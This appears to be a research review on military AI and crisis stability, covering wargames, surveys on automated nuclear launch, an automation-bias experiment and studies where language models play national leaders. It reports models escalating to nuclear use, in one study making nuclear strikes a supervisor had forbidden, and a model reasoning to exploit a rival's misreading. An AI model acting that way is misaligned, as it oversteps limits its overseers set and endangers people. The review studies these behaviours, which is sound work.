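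The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time. So they placed some value on the drone, but not enough to go to war over it.

Seven games is a very small sample. If three of the seven teams had been certain to strike whichever scenario they read, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. Even if half of all such teams would strike over a drone, four in a row would hold back about 6 per cent of the time. Lin-Greenberg rightly counts teams rather than players, because teammates' opinions are no longer independent after half an hour of arguing with each other.

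He also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, with five possible responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. This helps separate the effect of the aircraft type from that of the deaths, because the crewed version of the wargame had involved both a different type of aircraft and four deaths.

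However, the games were about uncrewed aircraft and had little to do with AI. A person flies a Predator by remote control, and no software made decisions in the scenario. Nobody played Katunia, so nobody responded to the American strikes. The results therefore show how players first respond to an attack, but not what happens afterwards.

They also do not show how often such attacks would happen. Lin-Greenberg reports from another of his wargames that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it has no crew. In a later talk, summarised in *The Remote Revolution* by Boston University's Pardee School, he argued that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, and he expected conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense. His games support the assumption that each incident is less likely to escalate without crews, but they do not show how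 many more incidents there would be.

If a rival expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone, drones may also be worse at deterring that rival. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. However, the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment to an ally, so allies and enemies may interpret the same deployment differently.

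### Fast forces in a crisis

RAND's wargame comes closest to testing the fear that machines will escalate before people can stop them. Its players handled a crisis in the Pacific in which the opposing forces included AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, a form of Schelling's brinkmanship. Outside a game, a rival could rarely see this setting, so a government might accept the extra danger of an automatic response without the rival noticing the signal.

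The evidence comes from one game, which RAND presents as exploratory. There was no parallel game with slower forces, so the same players might have escalated without any autonomous systems. In a tabletop game, someone also has to decide how the simulated machines react, and that decision can largely determine the result. The game shows that experienced people find this route to escalation plausible, but not how often people would take it.

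In crisis games in early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used random assignment to vary what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that these differences had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power regardless.

CSIS's finding is compatible with RAND's. A general staff may pay little attention to how sophisticated a rival's algorithms are until one of them does something alarming. CSIS may also have seen no effect because there were too few games to detect one, or because "a high level of AI" was too vague to influence anybody. Its finding is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI in a rival's forces frightens people into attacking, but we can learn little from it about what happens once fast systems start interacting.

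Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied a different pressure, which comes from a government's doubts about its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Their *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's NC3, and some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable to one. Most wargames give every player the same information, but Lin-Greenberg names an earlier article from this project as a notable exception.

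Fear of a cyberattack did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The larger danger was overconfidence, because teams with a cyber weapon were drawn towards more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerability to cyberattack encouraged teams to give subordinates launch authority in advance or to automate the launch. This fits Horowitz's prediction that states will be more tempted to automate if they doubt their ability to retaliate.

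The game is better evidence that automating a nuclear force is tempting than that governments would do it. A player can automate the force by writing a sentence on a form, whereas a real president would have to persuade generals to give up control and engineers to promise that the system worked, and would then have to live with the system after the crisis.

Wargames can also produce advice. CNAS and the Hoover Institution held a tabletop game with experts about American and Chinese drones, boats and small submarines in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the resulting report recommended that Washington lead in writing rules to keep uncrewed craft from colliding. This advice is useful as the considered opinion of people who had just worked on the problem, but it does not measure the risk.

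### Threats that a computer would carry out

In theory, an automatic nuclear response makes a threat easier to believe because no leader can lose his nerve at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens at least one nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

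In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automatic version they also confirm that the system is on. The first survey also stated that Putin or a computer, depending on the version, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line from later surveys because someone might be able to override a real system.

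Respondents judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should help cross it, and how likely Russia was to launch by mistake if NATO held back. The table shows how the automatic version changed the answers.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change (about 39 per cent in both versions) |
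| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

The 9-point change was a fall in MPs' support for military action, whereas the 13-point change was a rise in the public's fear of an accident. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first of the three surveys clearly found both effects.

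The effect on credibility among the public is the firmest result. It appeared in two separate samples, and in the first its p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect) was below 0.001. That puts the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval at about 5 points or more. The result for MPs is much less precise. Its p-value was about 0.02, which implies an interval from roughly 1 to 17 points. If the three outcomes tested were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong by luck alone would be about 6 per cent.

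The MPs' answers are also hard to reconcile with the theory that automation makes people back down by making them believe the threat. The MPs believed the threat equally in both versions but still conceded more to the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation is possible, but the survey did not test them. Every MP also read both versions, so some may have guessed the purpose of the comparison, although earlier research suggests that this seldom changes results much.

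Schelling argued that a threat must come with a promise to leave the rival alone if it complies. In the first survey, the machine raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if NATO held back. On those figures, holding back offered no more protection against the machine than against Putin. Yet 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the machine was in control, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin was. Respondents may have reacted more to the horror of the idea than to the odds. Or they may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once the crisis ended, in which case ending it quickly would make sense.

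These results give leaders only modest encouragement to use such a machine. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first survey still supported crossing Putin's line. Automation did not significantly increase respondents' sense of a Russian threat, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, so it seemed to have smaller drawbacks for the threatening side than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected. But they also think the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited", because they found no effect on credibility among MPs.

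The scenario also has respondents learn from their own intelligence agencies that the system exists and is running, which removes the hardest part of making the threat, proving this to the other side. The effect would probably shrink as respondents became less certain about the system. Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately chose a strong version of both threats and left the role of uncertainty to later research.

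An automated launch system can make a threat succeed and still be unsafe. Surveys can measure how much the system frightens an opponent, but not how often it would launch by mistake, because respondents can only guess at that.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Most armies say that a person will check what the software recommends. This helps only if the person rejects bad advice, which automation bias could prevent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured this bias among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public.

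Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. They could then keep or change their answer.

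Kahn and colleagues looked for bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the correct answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials they analysed, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Many of those trials involved correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. Considering only wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they found rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

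Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. The rate was 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The researchers conclude that people are much more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice.

That conclusion looks doubtful. The 702 people each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 trials should have included it, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The cadets' numbers match in the same way. The paper describes keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals seem to include trials in which the two already agreed. People who were right at first and received AI advice that agreed with them had no reason to switch, but may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

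The comparison of automation bias is probably still valid despite this problem. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets probably started with more correct answers, yet they switched fewer to wrong ones.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the matched public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their education helped. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. In that survey, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge judged it more accurately.

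But in the comparison with cadets, being at West Point significantly predicted errors, while a person's background in AI did not. The link with West Point might reflect military training, the kind of person the academy admits, or differences between American students in 2025 and young people from nine countries three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues restricted the public sample to people of 25 or younger who had attended university, which removes some of these differences but not all. They accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

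The cadets also responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and giving more weight to a tested adviser would be sensible if the label were accurate. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. An army that exaggerates how well a system has been tested could therefore make its officers less careful, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software.

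Other features of the task may have made the bias look smaller than it would be in real military use. Respondents committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The officer on shore who approves a burst from North's boat would more likely see the software's label first and may never form an opinion of his own. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm, which might be the worse mistake for an officer watching for missiles.

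Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion and write that the Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The Pentagon's inquiry only partly supports this account. The crew misread accurate data, but Aegis had not identified the airliner as civilian, so they had no such identification to reject.

The cadets were volunteers and not yet officers, and sorting pictures of aircraft for 12 minutes is very different from working a night in a command post. Still, the experiment makes it hard to claim that people simply obey machines, because even among the public, most of those who received wrong advice did not switch to it.

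### Why a game cannot give the odds of war

Wargame and survey scenarios begin after a crisis has started. Lin-Greenberg's players never had to decide whether to fly near Katunia, and Schwartz and Horowitz told their respondents that Russia had already invaded. Such studies can at most estimate how people respond to a particular crisis. Estimating the yearly probability of war would also require knowing how often such crises occur, and scenario writers have no data on that.

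A small number of games can also miss rare outcomes. If a certain kind of crisis would lead to war once in 100 times, seven games would produce no war about 93 per cent of the time, and the organisers might conclude that there was nothing to worry about. It would take about 300 games without a war to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 100. With one team of four in each game, that would require 1,200 experts to play the same scenario.

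Even then the figure would come from players who knew that nobody could die. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and compressed timetables may make players bolder than they would be in real life. Players could also be less bold than real leaders, since a tired and frightened minister might do things that an officer in a wargame would not consider.

Short scenarios also include facts that real leaders would have to guess, such as whether anybody ordered the burst from North's boat. Respondents who read that a malfunction caused the burst don't have to make that judgment. Leaving the cause open is closer to the real decision, but respondents then imagine different causes, which makes their answers harder to compare.

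Repeating a study is still worthwhile, even though it will not produce the odds of war. In Schwartz and Horowitz's second survey, the public again found automatic threats more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. With only the first survey, both results would have looked equally reliable. Lin-Greenberg's study is also worth repeating, preferably by a team with no stake in his theory.

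These studies would gain more from different kinds of players than from more of the same kind. Nearly all of them used Americans or Britons, so they don't show whether a Russian general would treat the loss of a drone as minor, or whether a Chinese officer would read an American autonomy setting as a signal. Those are the reactions that matter to an American planner. Expertise matters too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites mostly responded to changes in a scenario as the public did, but the MPs in their own study did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more credible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used 107 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, mainly to compare their choices with those of language models.

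The most useful experiment would put two live teams against each other and vary how their boats respond to fire. In half the games, North's and South's boats would wait for orders before firing back. In the other half, they would fire back automatically, and the players would learn what had happened a few rounds later. Neither side would know whether the first shot was ordered or accidental. The organisers could count how often the fighting spread and ask the players afterwards what they had thought the other side intended.

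If automatic replies raised the share of games that escalated from 20 to 50 per cent, a study would need about 40 games with them and 40 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With two teams of four in every game, that is about 640 players, more than the 580 that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer managed to recruit.

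## What happens when language models play a crisis

Researchers can get language models to play leaders in a simulated crisis more easily than they can recruit officers. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on a vast amount of human writing. Models are available at any hour, and researchers can rerun the same crisis with one sentence changed. Some researchers hope that models can replace people in wargames, which would work only if models acted as people do. Others want to know what models would recommend to officers who consult them, because that advice could influence a general even if the model would be a poor substitute for one.

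### How a simulation works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a simulation that runs like this:

1. Eight copies of one model each receive a country to lead, with a colour for a name and a history and aims based loosely on a real state. Some of the countries want to overturn the existing order.
2. The game opens with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident at all.
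3. Each day, every copy writes down its private reasoning and then picks up to three actions from a menu of 27, which runs from trade talks to nuclear attack. It can also send messages.
4. Each action changes figures such as a country's military capacity by a fixed amount. A separate language model writes a summary of the consequences, which the copies read before their next move.
5. The researchers score every action for severity and track the scores over 14 days.

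Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused this design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They explain that scores run from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so it would take 30 such steps to cancel out one nuclear attack.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. All five showed some form of escalation, and most did so even when the game opened peacefully. They tended to build up arms against each other, their escalation scores sometimes jumped without warning, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and others that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. Newer models have since replaced those tested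 in both studies.

It is hard to say whether the 2024 scores were high, because no people played the same game.

### Models and experts in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* compares how national-security experts and language models play the same crisis game. Its sample of experts grew from 107 to 214, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o (all since superseded) played separately. In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews, and the team has to plan what to do next.

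The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts took 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more restrained than the experts in one respect, choosing more often to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for automatic targeting more often than the experts did.

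The models were poor substitutes for individual people. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the simulated players showed what the study calls a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did.

The president's orders told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Yet GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these orders in its briefing than without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they chose to hold fire less often. An officer who added an order to avoid escalation would hardly expect more firing, but that order came last on the list, which may explain the result.

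### Nuclear crises with a deadline

The most elaborate of these simulations comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states resembling the Cold War superpowers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have replaced these three as well.

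In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

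Press accounts reported that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne does report tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. He gives the same figure for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". However, his count of tactical use includes any move scored at 450 or above, and two of those moves only threaten cities, without detonating a weapon. His totals also include moves that an accident made more severe than the model had chosen. The models may therefore have chosen to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 95 per cent of games, though they plainly did so often.

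Deadlines seemed to make a large difference, especially for GPT-5.2. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and reached the 450 line only 17 per cent of the time. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and crossed the line every time. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning a third of its matches instead of all of them.

Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories in the briefings. In one deadline scenario, the briefing warned that the side that hesitated would be annihilated and called for "decisive nuclear action". Another described the coming destruction of the regime and added that "all options must be considered". The best evidence for a deadline effect is a contest over mineral rights, because its briefing never mentioned nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still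 crossed the nuclear threshold in both its games. But whoever held more territory on the last turn won everything, so a model that struck on that turn faced no retaliation. A cleaner test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

The simulation also included accidents. Any move at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was an accident. Three games reached full nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a series of tactical strikes respectively, but the accident rule turned these moves into attacks on cities.

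These two attacks were accidental escalation, but a deliberate choice had made each of them possible. On Payne's scale, a slip of three steps can reach full nuclear war only from a score of 725 or more, so a government that stays below that score is safe from that particular accident. In another game, after an accident that looked deliberate, Gemini's reasoning was that the rival now probably thought Gemini more reckless than it was, and that Gemini should exploit this. Leaders might also be tempted to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

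Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and the models chose none of them in 329 turns. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield. A simpler explanation is that under his rules the more forceful side gained territory, so a model that conceded would usually have lost territory. The rules also weakened deterrence, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides ordered a full nuclear attack in the same turn. A side that struck alone could win. In the real world, missile submarines are meant to prevent this by surviving a first strike and retaliating.

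### One model, four different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler approach. Researchers from CSIS and the technology company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a list. Each model answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

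In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

The models' answers often varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

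Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision on the last turn of a board game. One country has nuclear weapons, the other has none, and launching guarantees victory without retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. In the version where the nuclear country is already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

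Touchent then told the same model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original launch rate of 40 per cent, although it contained nothing about nuclear weapons. By contrast, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs of this scenario but in every French and Portuguese run.

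All three of these 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the set-up:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from a list, with nothing to win | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns | Reached the 450 line 17 per cent of the time |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns | Reached the 450 line in every game |
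| Touchent | One move left, launching wins, no retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

Part of the difference arises because each game gives a model several chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its moves, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games. That is close to Payne's result without a deadline, but it cannot explain the last two rows, where the rules or the briefing made a nuclear attack look like the way to win and GPT-5.2 mostly chose it.

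These percentages show how a model behaves under particular rules, so none of them can serve as the probability that it would recommend a nuclear strike.

### Do the games only measure their own rules?

The prompts and menus may determine the general level of escalation, but they don't produce all of it, because models that received the same prompts behaved very differently. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. In the benchmark, GLM recommended nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. Comparisons between models in the same test are therefore more informative than any single rate.

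To check whether their fixed lists of options had distorted the answers, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them, so the fixed lists seem to have had a limited effect there. They had a larger effect on questions about arms control, where models had to choose between cooperating and refusing. In 14 of 24 answers, models rejected both and proposed cooperation with conditions. The benchmark's finding that GLM and Gemini refuse to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time is therefore little guide to what they would advise if they could answer freely.

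Another possible explanation is that models escalate because their training texts are full of dramatic wars, since diplomacy that quietly works makes a dull story. Payne points to Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Elbaum and Panter note that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models in the 2024 study, and it was the only one without the later training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. This fits the idea that the texts create the tendency and later training reduces it, but the evidence comes from only one model, and companies do not disclose their training data. Even if the explanation is right, the models that officers consult are trained on the same texts. It would be reassuring only if models were less likely to escalate when given a dry staff memo than a thriller-like briefing, which researchers could test directly.

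Models may also respond differently because they can detect that they are in a game. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the scenario was a simulation, but its countries were named after colours, which is a fairly obvious clue. Touchent chose the board game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the decision was presented as a game, models answered and often launched. That is a good reason to distrust launch rates from games as a guide to real emergencies. However, officers at headquarters routinely plan with exercises and hypothetical cases, which could produce the same behaviour. Refusals were also very rare in the benchmark, which used real countries.

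No state is known to have given a chatbot the authority to launch weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. These are good reasons not to read the studies as forecasts of machines starting a nuclear war, but they don't address the concern about the advice models give. Elbaum and Panter, who oppose restrictions on such software, write that American national-security customers already use language models, and they expect officers to ask the models for ways to deter Russia after a troop movement.

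People can reject bad advice, as most of the West Point cadets did when a supposed AI adviser mislabelled an aircraft. But the cadets could check the label by looking at the aircraft's wings. An officer reading a list of five options can't check in the same way whether a nuclear threat belongs on it, and may never learn that the model would have left the threat out if asked again.

### Simple changes that lower the scores

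If a few words in a prompt can change the result so much, users might choose words that make the advice calmer. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They started with the peaceful opening from the 2024 simulation and changed either the wording of the prompt or the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each version ten times.

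| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add about 50 words of research on escalation | Not stated | 8 per cent |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Ask the model to write about de-escalation before it acts | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

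The countries took a total of about six nuclear actions over the ten games with no changes, and none with the de-escalation prompt. Scores rose over the 14 days in every version, but they ended about 40 per cent lower with the de-escalation prompt or the lowest temperature than with no changes.

Lowering a model's temperature makes it give its most likely answer more often, whether that answer is restraint or attack. Suppose a model chooses restraint 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so attacks fall to about 6 per cent. But if the model had chosen attack 60 per cent of the time, the same change would raise attacks to about 69 per cent.

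In the benchmark, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to questions on which its runs disagreed, so a lower temperature might remove many of them. It would probably change Gemini's answers less, because they were already consistent. A lower temperature could also hide a problem, because an officer who received the same bad recommendation five times might take the repetition as a sign of confidence.

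The de-escalation prompt worked best, but it largely tests whether a model follows an instruction to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a country that gave in to every demand could get an excellent score. A commander who wanted bolder options could use the same technique to get them. Instructions to de-escalate may also backfire, as in *Human vs. Machine*, where orders that included avoiding escalation made GPT-3.5 more aggressive.

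Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is good evidence that a user can easily change how much the model they tested escalates, even without technical skill. But it is weak support for a general policy, because it covers one small model in one peaceful scenario. They argue that the small model was a hard test because it had so little safety training, but a larger model might respond differently to the same words.

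### What would make the results useful to a headquarters

A staff officer would normally use a model with standing instructions, a store of documents and perhaps maps or databases, each of which could change its advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the complete system that an organisation uses, not the model alone. Researchers would have to repeat the test after every update, since a new version may behave differently under the same instructions.

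The questions should also resemble staff work. The system could receive a day's worth of reports, some of them wrong, and draft options for a commander instead of picking from a menu. Researchers would record how often the options included a strike or a nuclear threat, how high it ranked, and whether the system had asked for more information first. Some cases should involve an incident whose cause is known to the researchers but hidden from the system, such as a patrol boat firing without orders, to measure how often the system treats an accident as an attack.

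Experts need to answer the same cases to give a baseline for judging the models. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 10 per cent of answers is alarming if experienced officers do so in 1 per cent, but cautious if they do so in 30 per cent. The benchmark has no human answers because experts disagree so much that its designers would have needed a large and varied group. Measuring that disagreement would also be useful, because it would show whether a model's inconsistency is any greater than the differences between experts.

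The staff's decisions after reading the advice matter most. Researchers could give half the teams in an exercise the real system and have the other half work without it, then compare their recommendations. If the models that escalate most in cheap multiple-choice tests also shifted their teams' recommendations furthest towards force, armies could use those tests to choose between products. Nobody has shown this link yet, and the benchmark results give some reason to doubt it. GLM and Gemini were the two models most likely to refuse arms-control cooperation, but only GLM was among the most forceful in a crisis. If results do not carry over from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, they may not carry over to a command post.

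Allied headquarters would also have to run these tests in more than one language. Touchent's results suggest that an American and a Japanese officer who put the same crisis to the same model, each in their own language, could receive different advice without knowing it.

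## What systems now in use show

In the wars of 2022 to 2026, armies used AI without waiting for such tests. They used it to steer drones during the last part of an attack and to help staffs choose targets. These wars had real stakes, unlike games, but much of what outsiders know about the software comes from the armies, the companies that sell it, or anonymous officials. AI's effect on stability depends on whether it made the fighting faster, extended it to more targets, or caused one side to misread the other.

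### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Some Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, or "last mile targeting", which lets them finish an attack after the enemy has jammed the pilot's signal. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's claim that AI-equipped drones can also recognise military equipment in live video and navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored images.

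CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a more cautious account, in which AI takes over particular jobs, such as analysing footage, tracking a target or flying the last stretch towards it, but the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

The hardest weapon to classify is the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses far behind the front. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes drones of this type as homing in "semi-autonomously", while the defence publisher Janes (2026) says the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon system if it flies to an area and picks out a lorry by itself, but not if it follows a lorry that an operator has marked on his screen, because a person has then selected the target.

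People who have worked with such drones disagree about how capable they are. Bryan Pickens, a former American soldier who has fought alongside Ukrainian special forces, claims in Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia* that in advanced cases operators only define the target and general parameters. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and performed badly with vehicles on uneven ground.

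One unnamed defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. RSIS cites analysts who identified 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May. The figures cover different months and kinds of target, so they do not contradict each other, but outsiders have probably confirmed only a small part of what the source described.

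AI has almost certainly widened the scope of this war. Jamming used to give supply lorries some protection, but The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, reports that drones with terminal guidance have helped to severely disrupt Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres from the front. AI has probably also raised the pace of the war, though the drones' low price, a few thousand dollars each, may matter as much as their software.

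There is much less reason to think that military AI has made Russia misread Ukraine. The two countries have been fighting openly since 2022, so a Russian general does not have to wonder whether Ukraine meant to attack his lorries. The burst from North's patrol boat, by contrast, was dangerous because North and South were still at peace.

### Target selection in Iran and Gaza

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April (Vision of Humanity, 2026). American staffs planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. The system came out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*).

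Officials have openly confirmed using AI. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds but that humans always made the final decision (Sandboxx, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model, Claude, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

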